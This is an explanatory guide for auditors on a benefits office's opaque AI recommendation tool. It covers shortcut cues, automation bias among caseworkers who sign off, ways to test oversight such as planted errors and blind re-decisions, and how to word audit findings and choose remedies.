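Suppose the auditor sorts her 255 stripped files by age. The tool still recommends a grant for all 120 claimants over 55, but for only 110 of the 135 younger ones. It may be treating age as evidence of illness. She can test this by changing the dates of birth and rerunning the stripped files. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the pattern, since the tool was right about everyone in both groups.

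### When an unfamiliar cue is legitimate

A cue can be odd and still be reliable. For example, people who are too ill to work are older on average. A model may also use real patterns that no caseworker has spotted. If the auditor calls every unfamiliar cue a shortcut, she will reject some of what the tool does best.

The objection has some merit, because a cue can be legitimate for one purpose and dangerous for another. Caruana (2022) says the pneumonia model is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, whereas a hospital deciding whom to send home would be withdrawing that care.

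An auditor should therefore ask whether the cue would stay reliable once people acted on the tool's output. In a less obvious example from the pneumonia data, the readable model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 rated patients as lower-risk if nobody had measured their blood urea, probably because doctors don't usually order that test for people who look healthy. The missing test is a sensible cue as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. It would become useless if the hospital began testing everyone, and misleading if it stopped testing to save money.

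The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care. They didn't remove the patterns right away, but proposed to investigate first and edit the model if they were right. An auditor who finds a strange cue can likewise report it as unexplained until someone has investigated it.

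She also has to ask whether the office may use the cue at all. Under the rules for deciding claims, neither age nor the paper form is evidence of illness or income, so a refusal can't properly rest on either, however well it predicts the right answer. The office could still use the form for another purpose, such as predicting which households will need help with their claim.

The question is harder to answer when no rule defines the evidence. Suppose the office has a separate tool that flags payslips as possible forgeries, and the auditor discovers that it relies on slightly uneven spacing between letters, which staff had never noticed. She could take 100 flagged payslips that staff had considered genuine and 100 unflagged ones, and ask the employers whether they issued them. If the employers disown 60 of the flagged payslips and two of the unflagged ones, the spacing helps identify forgeries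 that staff had missed.

She would still need to repeat the check with employers whose payslips weren't in the training data. Perhaps one company's payroll software produces uneven spacing, and most of the forgeries in the training data imitated that company's payslips. The tool would then flag honest employees of any other company that used the same software. Even if uneven spacing helps identify forgeries at every employer, 40 of the 100 flagged payslips in her check were genuine, so a flag would justify a call to the employer but not a refusal.

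## Whether a human reviewer can supply the missing reasons

A caseworker at the benefits office signs every decision before it goes out, including the refusal of the household with a monthly income of 2,150. The office may argue that her signature makes up for the missing rationale, since someone who knows the rules has looked at the claim and agreed with the decision. Whether it does depends on what she did before signing, which the file may not show.

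### What a signature can stand for

The reviewer may have approved the tool's recommendation to refuse the claim simply because nothing looked odd. If so, the only reason she could honestly give is that the tool recommended it, which doesn't explain to the household what about its claim justified refusal.

She may instead have seen "refuse", searched the file for something to support it, and written "income 2,150, limit 2,000". That statement is true, but it is her real reason only if she would have overruled the tool had the payslips shown 1,950. Finding reasons to fit the output is riskier for claims that need judgment. If two adults share a kitchen but keep separate bank accounts, a caseworker can support whichever output she saw, citing the kitchen for "refuse" or the accounts for "grant".

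Or she may have worked out the income and household size and recorded her decision and reasons before looking at the tool's recommendation. Of these practices, only this one reliably produces real reasons for the decision. Her reasons don't show what the tool based its recommendation on, but if it relied on the paper form, that shortcut can't have influenced a decision she had already made. If she changes her mind after seeing the recommendation, she has to record why, or the final decision is just another approval of the tool's answer.

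The FRC tells audit firms that reviewing an AI tool's output "may involve forming an independent view". Karas and Asadi conclude from the Canadian immigration cases that software can't replace an officer's duty to consider the application.

### When the advice is wrong

An office that relies on approval assumes that a trained person will notice a bad recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. A benefits tool that is right 99.5% of the time would give caseworkers much more reason to trust it than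 ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists.

Training doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on average and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the three affected cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

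These experiments may exaggerate the problem in some workplaces. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did used online crowdworkers with no stake in the answers.

However, reviewers may check a more accurate tool less carefully. Errors were common in both medical experiments, and readers who see a mistake every few cases have some reason to stay alert. If the benefits tool is wrong once in 200 claims, a caseworker may go weeks without seeing an error. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI tool read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose tool was deliberately imperfect.

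Reviewers can also overrule advice that is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23).

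People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were stronger at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

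That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Its successor, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

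Both analyses measure performance, and an office may have other reasons to need a person to decide, such as a legal requirement. But an office with a very accurate tool shouldn't assume that a reviewer's signature makes its decisions more accurate.

### Whether an explanation helps the reviewer

The office might hope that caseworkers would catch more errors if the tool explained itself. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, is the best-known test of this idea. Hospital clinicians in 13 American states read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

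According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4% over the baseline. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not reduce the harm. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* adds that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so the clinicians were misled even though they could see the shortcut. A caseworker who reads "main factor: paper form" might likewise sign off on the decision.

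Results are more mixed for the written explanations that language models produce. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI, while the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points above the control group and 7.2 above the group with the diagnosis alone.

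Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures give that conclusion little support. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with reasoning and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time when it came alone. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, although the reasoning still showed an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this. The reasoning may mainly have helped radiologists accept correct diagnoses. Radiologists were most often misled by the ranked list, following a wrong first choice between 63.3% and 80.0% of the time.

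*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, using questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People recovered from 47.5% of wrong AI answers when they saw a language model's explanation, which is still less than half, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answer. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument. A claim with payslips attached is similar in that respect, so a caseworker may benefit more from an explanation than the clinicians did.

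The kind of supporting material a reviewer sees may matter more than the amount. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check sentences written by an AI model for factual accuracy. People relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but not when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that people missed errors when the supporting material recommended an answer. The benefit of showing only the evidence may not last, though, since it stopped helping Jain and colleagues' raters as they gained practice.

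The office could apply this by showing the caseworker the payslips and the income limit but hiding the recommendation until she has decided. It could also ask her separate questions, such as what the household earned in March and whether the two adults cook together. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's top two answers helped people when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. People who answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. The caseworker's answers to the separate questions would also give the office most of its written reasons.

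People who decide before seeing a recommendation can still switch to a wrong one. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and of the US Military Academy identified something themselves, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. One group switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of instances, and the other in 3.9%. If the benefits office stores the caseworker's first answer, though, an auditor can at least see whether she switched.

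### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Real caseworkers may behave differently from people in experiments. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers at public employment agencies predictions of how long job seekers would stay unemployed. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not as the scheme's designers intended, so the benefits auditor needs evidence about this office.

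Offices usually offer the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that staff overruled. Suppose caseworkers overruled 60 of the year's 20,000 recommendations, or 0.3%. That might look like rubber-stamping, but a tool that is nearly always right leaves little to overrule. The same 60 overrides could come from very different offices:

| | Very careful staff, 60 tool errors | Fairly careful staff, 100 tool errors | Careless staff, 100 tool errors |
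|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides that corrected an error | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Overrides that introduced an error | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 0 | 40 | 120 |

In the last column, the office would have made fewer mistakes by sending out every recommendation unread. The auditor can't tell from the 300 correct recommendations which column applies, because they are compatible with up to about 200 errors a year.

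She can start by working through the 60 overruled claims herself. If 40 of the overrides were mistaken, she can rule out the first two columns. If all 60 were justified, she still can't tell the first column from the second, because any errors the caseworkers missed are among the recommendations they accepted.

### Timing, planted errors and blind decisions

The 300 files give only the date of each decision, but the office's software may record when a caseworker opened a claim and when she signed it. If the auditor needs at least four minutes to read even a simple claim, and the median sign-off takes one minute, most caseworkers can't have read the documents. Long times prove less, because a claim may stay open on the screen over lunch. Comparing kinds of claim is more revealing, because a caseworker who is really deciding should take longer over two adults at one address than over an income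 far above the limit.

The auditor should also try overruling the tool herself to see how much effort it takes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An office encourages its staff to agree with the tool if agreeing takes one click but disagreeing requires a form and a manager's approval.

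The office can measure the caseworkers' catch rate with planted errors, as the auditor can measure her own. It copies 60 claims that it rightly granted, changes the names, marks them "refuse", and adds five a month to the ordinary queue. Someone must intercept these cases before any letter goes out. Five planted errors among about 250 genuine refusals a month shouldn't make staff more watchful than usual.

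Suppose the caseworkers overrule 12 of the 60 planted errors, a catch rate of 20%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 32%. If 20 of the year's overrides on real cases corrected an error, the tool probably made about 100 errors, and the caseworkers missed 80 of them. Given the range, the total could be from about 60 to 190. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A household that plainly qualifies but is labeled "refuse" is probably easier to spot than a real error, so the true catch rate for real errors may be lower.

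Planted errors work best where the rules settle the claim. For claims that need judgment, the auditor can have other caseworkers from the same office decide again without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first decision. She might pick 100 claims in which the tool recommended refusal because it treated two adults as one household, and distribute them at random among these caseworkers. Suppose the original caseworkers refused 98 of the claims and the second group refuses only 81. The gap of 17 is a rough measure of how much the recommendation influenced the original decisions. All 17 refusals may be defensible, but they probably reflect the tool's recommendation more than the caseworkers' own judgment.

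The blind test is much less useful for the household with an income of 2,150, because a second caseworker would also refuse that claim, whether or not the first one had read it.

### What independent review costs

The office bought the tool to save time, but a caseworker who reads everything saves much less. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians using a language model averaged 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

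Suppose an independent decision with written reasons takes 30 minutes and an approval takes one. Without the tool, 20,000 claims would take 10,000 hours a year. With it, the total depends on how many claims caseworkers decide for themselves:

| Claims decided independently | Hours a year | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 9,670 |
| The 3,000 that the tool would refuse | 1,780 | 8,220 |
| Those 3,000 and 3,000 random grants | 3,230 | 6,770 |
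| All 20,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

If caseworkers receive only the claims that the tool would refuse, as in the second row, they know its recommendation before they open the file. Mixing in an equal number of grants hides the recommendation again, and the office still keeps about two thirds of the saving. The office would spend 2,900 more hours than on approvals alone, or just under an hour for each refusal that gains real reasons.

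Caseworkers also make mistakes, which the office can use the tool to find. After a caseworker records her decision, the software shows her the tool's recommendation, and a colleague settles any disagreement. If caseworkers are wrong on 3% of the 6,000 claims and the tool is wrong on 100, there would be at most 280 disagreements, and settling them would take another 140 hours.

An office that only wants fewer errors has easier options. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation based on three other language models, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The office could also ask people to review only the claims the tool is unsure about.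 When Jain and colleagues did this with 280 of 1,918 sentences, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the human raters also saw the evidence the assistant had found.

Neither option does much to supply the missing reasons. A traffic light gives a caseworker no information about the household to record, and a household that the tool refuses with high confidence needs a reason as much as any other.

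The office would do better to divide the claims by whether they need judgment. Where the rules settle a claim, a simple program can record the reason, and a caseworker can check it against the payslips. The office would then need independent decisions only for the roughly 600 refusals a year that depend on judgment, mixed with about as many grants that raise the same questions. Those decisions would take 600 hours. One minute for each of the other claims would bring the total to about 910 hours, although checking payslips properly would add more.

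## Writing the audit finding

By the time the benefits auditor writes her report, she has checked the recommendations, rerun the tool and looked at how caseworkers sign off decisions. She still has to decide whether the missing reasons amount to a finding and, if so, what the office should do about 3,000 refusals that were probably right.

### From the evidence to a result

Her report has four possible results. "No finding" means the gap breaks no rule and leaves no serious risk. A documentation deficiency means a record that should exist is missing. A control deficiency means the office's own checks wouldn't reliably reveal a wrong output or an improper basis. The most serious result is that the office must decide some claims again.

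The table below is a synthesis of the laws, standards and tests in the earlier sections, and no audit body has adopted it.

| Question | No finding if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require a recorded reason? | It doesn't, or the reason is on file | Documentation deficiency where the rules allowed only one answer; decisions to retake where the claim needed judgment |
| Can anyone recover the basis of the output? | A rerun reproduces the output, and tested changes explain it | Documentation deficiency if the office must be able to explain the output; if not, the next two questions settle the matter |
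| Did anyone verify outcomes tightly enough for the stakes? | The upper bound on errors is below a limit that the office set in advance | Control deficiency |
| Did the tool pass the shortcut tests? | It responded to the decisive evidence and ignored irrelevant details | Control deficiency; also decisions to retake where the shortcut may have changed the outcome or the law forbids its use |

The auditor answers all four questions and leads with the most serious result. If a statute requires reasons, she should also say plainly that the office broke the law, because "documentation deficiency" understates the breach. The first row is stricter than an English court might be, but an auditor only makes recommendations, so she can reasonably ask for more than a court would order.

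An auditor can report no finding against an opaque tool if no law requires an explanation and the office has tested the tool well enough. How much testing is enough depends on the harm an error would do. If the office would tolerate wrong refusals in at most 1% of cases, the auditor's 45 correct refusals wouldn't be enough, because they are compatible with an error rate as high as 6.4%.

If nobody has run the shortcut tests, the auditor should report that the tool is untested. The lack of testing is a control deficiency, but it isn't evidence that the tool uses a shortcut.

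US federal agencies already classify correct payments with missing paperwork in a similar way. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Transmittal of Appendix C to OMB Circular A-123* (2021), a payment is "technically improper" if the right recipient received the right amount but the agency failed to follow a statute or regulation, such as one requiring evidence before payment. If only the agency's own procedures required the missing document, the payment is proper. If reviewers can't tell whether the payment was right, they class it as "unknown".

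*Improper Payments*, an April 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts technically improper payments at $8.4 billion and unknown payments at $14.3 billion for the 2025 fiscal year. Both count towards the total of about $186 billion in improper payments.

The Office of Management and Budget also tells agencies to review whether a missed requirement was needed to pay the right person the right amount. A written reason often wouldn't be needed for that, since the benefits office reached 300 right answers without one. But this test leaves out the household's need for a reason it can contest, so the auditor shouldn't use the test alone to excuse the missing reasons.

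### How audit offices have worded similar findings

The Australian National Audit Office reported on a closely similar case in February 2025, when it examined AI at the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). The ATO had 43 AI models of its own in use. Some of them assess claims for work-related expenses and pick out taxpayers for officers to review. For two of these models, the ATO reported "strike rates" of 97.86% and 99.60%, meaning that officers adjusted at least one claim in nearly every case they closed.

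The auditors didn't treat these figures as sufficient. The ATO hadn't documented why it weighted certain criteria as it did in two other parts of the same system. The auditors concluded that the ATO might be technically able to reproduce a result, but that its "ability to explain the rationale for that result may be limited". They rated the ATO's arrangements for AI as partly effective and recommended, among other things, that it specify requirements for reproducibility and auditability. The ATO agreed to all seven recommendations.

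The strike rates are also weaker evidence than they look. They cover only taxpayers the models selected, so they can't show how many incorrect claims the models missed. And the ATO's regular reports didn't compare the rates with those from before it introduced the models.

The ATO told the auditors that developing two of its models had involved no risks. The auditors reported that the ATO "did not provide evidence of how this assessment was made", without claiming that the assessment was wrong or that nobody had made one. The benefits auditor can copy this wording and write that the office gave her no evidence of testing, since that is all she knows from an empty file.

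Earlier audits in the Netherlands had an easier task in one respect. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) found that it could analyse the algorithms it was auditing and that they weren't black boxes. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) described risks including inadequate control over an algorithm's performance, bias and data leaks.

Findings about faulty algorithms need less explaining than findings about missing rationales, because readers can see the harm. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that Dutch justice inspectors criticised the probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess the risk of reoffending in about 44,000 cases a year. The benefits auditor can't point to a wrong decision, so she has to explain why the missing rationale matters even though the results were right.

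### Wording for refusals that needed reasons

Suppose a statute requires the office to record its reason for every refusal, and caseworkers followed the tool in all 45 refusals in the sample. The auditor asked for test reports and received none. Her finding might read:

> The law requires the office to record its reason for every refusal. We drew 300 of the year's 20,000 claims at random, and the office had refused 45 of them. All 45 refusals were correct under the benefit rules, but none of the files contains a reason. We conclude that at least 2,800 of the year's 3,000 refusals lack one. For 36 of the 45 claims, the rules allowed only a refusal. For the other nine, the office had to judge whether two adults formed one household, and nothing on file shows why it decided that they did. The office should decide those nine claims again, along with any others like them. We estimate that there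 are about 600 such claims in the year, with a range of 300 to 1,000. The office gave us no evidence that anyone had tested the decision aid before staff began using it. We reran the 45 claims on the same version, and when we changed only the type of form, from paper to online, 38 recommendations changed from "refuse" to "grant". Changing the reference number had no effect. The type of form is not a ground for refusal under the rules. We do not know what the caseworkers relied on. Among the claims we did not check, as many as 190 refusals in the year could be wrong. We calculated our limits so that a sample like ours would mislead us no more than about one time in 20.

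The finding combines three of the four results: missing records, weak controls and some decisions that need to be retaken. Its first paragraph says together that the outcomes were correct and that the reasons were not recorded, so that nobody can easily quote one without the other.

The figure of 2,800 comes from the same formula as the bound on errors, applied here to refusals with a recorded reason. If fewer than about 94% of the year's refusals lacked a recorded reason, a random sample of 45 would include at least one refusal with a reason more than 95% of the time.

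In the finding, the auditor doesn't say that the paper form caused the 45 households to lose their benefit. Those households weren't entitled to it under the auditor's reading of the rules, and a caseworker may have had a good reason that she never wrote down. The auditor also doesn't call the tool accurate, because a reader might take that as approval to keep using it. An annex should list each claim with the auditor's calculation and the result of each rerun, so that the office can challenge them.

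### Wording for a tool that only orders the queue

Suppose instead that the office uses the same tool only to rank claims, so that caseworkers see likely grants first and eligible households get their money sooner. Caseworkers decide every claim themselves and record their reasons. No law requires a reason for a claim's place in the queue.

In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported on five high-impact AI uses that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its work. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two of the five had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data quality testing. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* adds that the IRS said it had done the data quality testing.

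The inspectors warned that without written procedures the AI "may" produce inaccurate, biased or unreliable outputs. That is a finding about controls, and they could make it without showing that the IRS had selected the wrong returns. The benefits auditor has somewhat more to go on, because she can measure how long households waited:

> The office uses a decision aid to rank claims, and caseworkers then decide each claim and record their own reasons. The law does not require a reason for a claim's place in the queue, so we make no finding about the lack of one. The aid tends to rank paper claims below online claims from similar households. We reran 240 online claims with only the form changed to paper, and 212 of them moved down the queue. Among the 255 households in our sample that received the benefit, the median wait was 9 days for the 240 that claimed online and 24 days for the 15 that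 claimed on paper. Fifteen paper claims are too few for a precise estimate of the delay, and some of it may come from scanning paper forms. The office gave us no evidence that it had tested the aid or compared waiting times. All 300 decisions were correct, but we did not test whether caseworkers judge a claim more strictly when it reaches them late.

This is a control deficiency, and no decisions need to be retaken. The finding no longer includes the missing rationale, but it still includes the shortcut, because an eligible family that submits a paper claim may wait two weeks longer for money.

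The last limit matters because caseworkers who know that likely refusals come last may treat a low place in the queue as a recommendation. If a blind test showed that they did, the tool would be influencing decisions, and the auditor would have to answer the table's questions again, treating the tool as one that recommends.

### Choosing a remedy

Recording reasons from now on is the least disruptive remedy. Software can record them where the rules settle the claim, as long as it also saves the version of the rule. Caseworkers can record them for claims that need judgment. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Enable AI auditing*, part of the Australian government's technical standard, suggests making decisions and changes traceable from a system's requirements to its effects in operation. The benefits office could do this by linking each refusal to the rule applied and to the test report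 for the version of the tool used.

Better records won't fix a faulty tool, though. If 38 of 45 recommendations depend on the paper form, the tool will still rely on that form after the office starts documenting its refusals properly.

The office can also narrow what the tool does. It might let the tool recommend grants but have caseworkers decide every other claim, or not use the tool for claims that need judgment. Australian senators have tried to narrow a tool's role by law. Since November 2025, the country's aged-care system has required the use of a tool that classifies people for funding, based on data collected by human assessors. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the assessors couldn't override the tool, and that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill requiring the tool to support the assessors'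 professional judgment and not replace it, but the lower house hadn't voted on it when the article appeared.

The number of requests doesn't show how often the tool was wrong, because the article doesn't give the number of assessments. The bill's approach is also limited for the benefits office, where caseworkers can already overrule the tool and that power hasn't led to any written reasons.

For claims that the rules settle, the best remedy is to replace the tool with a readable model, such as a simple program that applies the rules and records the reason. Before switching, the office could run the new program beside the old tool for a month and have a caseworker examine every claim on which the two disagree.

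Some deficiencies are so serious that an agency should stop using the tool before it has a replacement. Under the federal memo that the inspectors applied to the IRS, agencies must safely stop using any high-impact AI function that doesn't meet the minimum practices, as ExecutiveGov explains. A benefits office that discovers its tool is using nationality should likewise stop following the tool's recommendations that day, even if every recommendation it has checked was correct.

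### What to do about past decisions that were right

The office should leave the old reason fields empty. When it replaces the tool, it should keep the old version and the stored claims, since households may still ask how they were treated.

It can then run the rules program on all 3,000 refusals. The program will find wrong refusals among the claims that the rules settle and set aside the claims that need judgment. If the auditor's estimate is right, the program will set aside about 600 claims and confirm most of the other 2,400 or so refusals.

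For each confirmed refusal, a caseworker checks the program's figures against the documents and sends the household a letter with the reason and the date she wrote it. The office should also accept a late appeal, because the household couldn't sensibly contest an unexplained refusal. In countries where courts distrust reasons written after the decision, the office can formally decide the claim again, which takes little extra work when only one answer is possible.

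The other 600 claims need a new decision from a caseworker who hasn't seen the tool's recommendation or the earlier result. Some households will receive the benefit even though the auditor considered their first refusal correct. The office should pay them from the date of the original claim.

At five minutes for each letter and 30 for each new decision, the work would take about 500 hours. That is a lot of time for decisions that were mostly right, but it is only about 5% of the time the office saves in a year by approving the tool's recommendations without further work. If the office can't do all of the work, it should start with the 600 cases, where a new decision is most likely to change the outcome.

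The office can generally leave correct grants alone unless the law requires reasons for those too. Deciding all 17,000 again would take 8,500 hours and frighten families who have done nothing wrong. Similarly, the Office of Management and Budget considers that there is nothing to recover from a technically improper payment, because the recipient was entitled to the money.

### Penalties and invented reasons

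If the auditor announces that every missing reason will count against the office next year, the office could comply within a week by having a language model write a one-sentence reason under each refusal, without anyone reading the payslips.

If the auditor excuses missing reasons whenever the result is right, the office has little motive to record any. Staff have to write a reason before anyone knows which decisions are wrong. If 100 of the 3,000 refusals are wrong, a missing reason would count against the office in only one refusal out of 30, and only if somebody noticed the mistake. An office that trusted its tool might stop writing reasons, and then the 100 households with the best grounds for appeal would have no recorded reasons to contest.

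Published audits contain some indirect evidence on both effects, although they were not designed to measure either. At the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), staff had signed checklists stating that all 33 design documents for a group of models were "reviewed and accepted". The Australian National Audit Office found no evidence of approval for 15 of them, a gap that an auditor who looked only at the checklists would have missed. The ATO explained that it finalises the documents when it delivers a model and may record updates elsewhere, so the cause may have been poor filing.

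A record can also be false without anyone intending to deceive. Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* describes a report by Ontario's Auditor General on AI tools that write up doctors' conversations with patients. The province's procurement agency had approved suppliers whose tools produced notes with incorrect or invented information. Officials replied that doctors must review the notes. A benefits office that let a model write the reasons for its decisions would similarly depend on caseworkers to review those reasons.

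The IRS audit fits the other effect, since managers told the inspectors that better documentation would help but, according to FedScoop, hadn't made it a priority. New York City's law on AI in hiring has a related problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city found violations especially hard to identify when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish the required bias audits. An employer that published a poor audit might therefore have been easier to catch than one that published nothing. The newsletter doesn't claim that any employer stayed silent for that reason.

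American payment law avoids part of the dilemma. According to GAO, when missing documents prevent an agency from telling whether a payment was proper, the agency must include it in its estimate of improper payments. But the agency isn't penalised for lacking a document that no law requires and no reviewer needs to make that judgement.

The benefits auditor could adopt a similar rule. A missing reason would count as a deficiency if the law required a reason or if nobody could check the decision without one. She should treat an invented reason as worse than a missing one, and an honest note that the basis is unknown as better than either.

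That rule would work only if the auditor checked some of the reasons. A caseworker who never opened the payslips could still invent a reason that happens to be true of the household. The auditor could draw 60 reasons at random and compare each with the documents and the times the caseworker opened them. If one reason in ten were invented, her sample would almost certainly include an invented one, though she would still have to recognise it.
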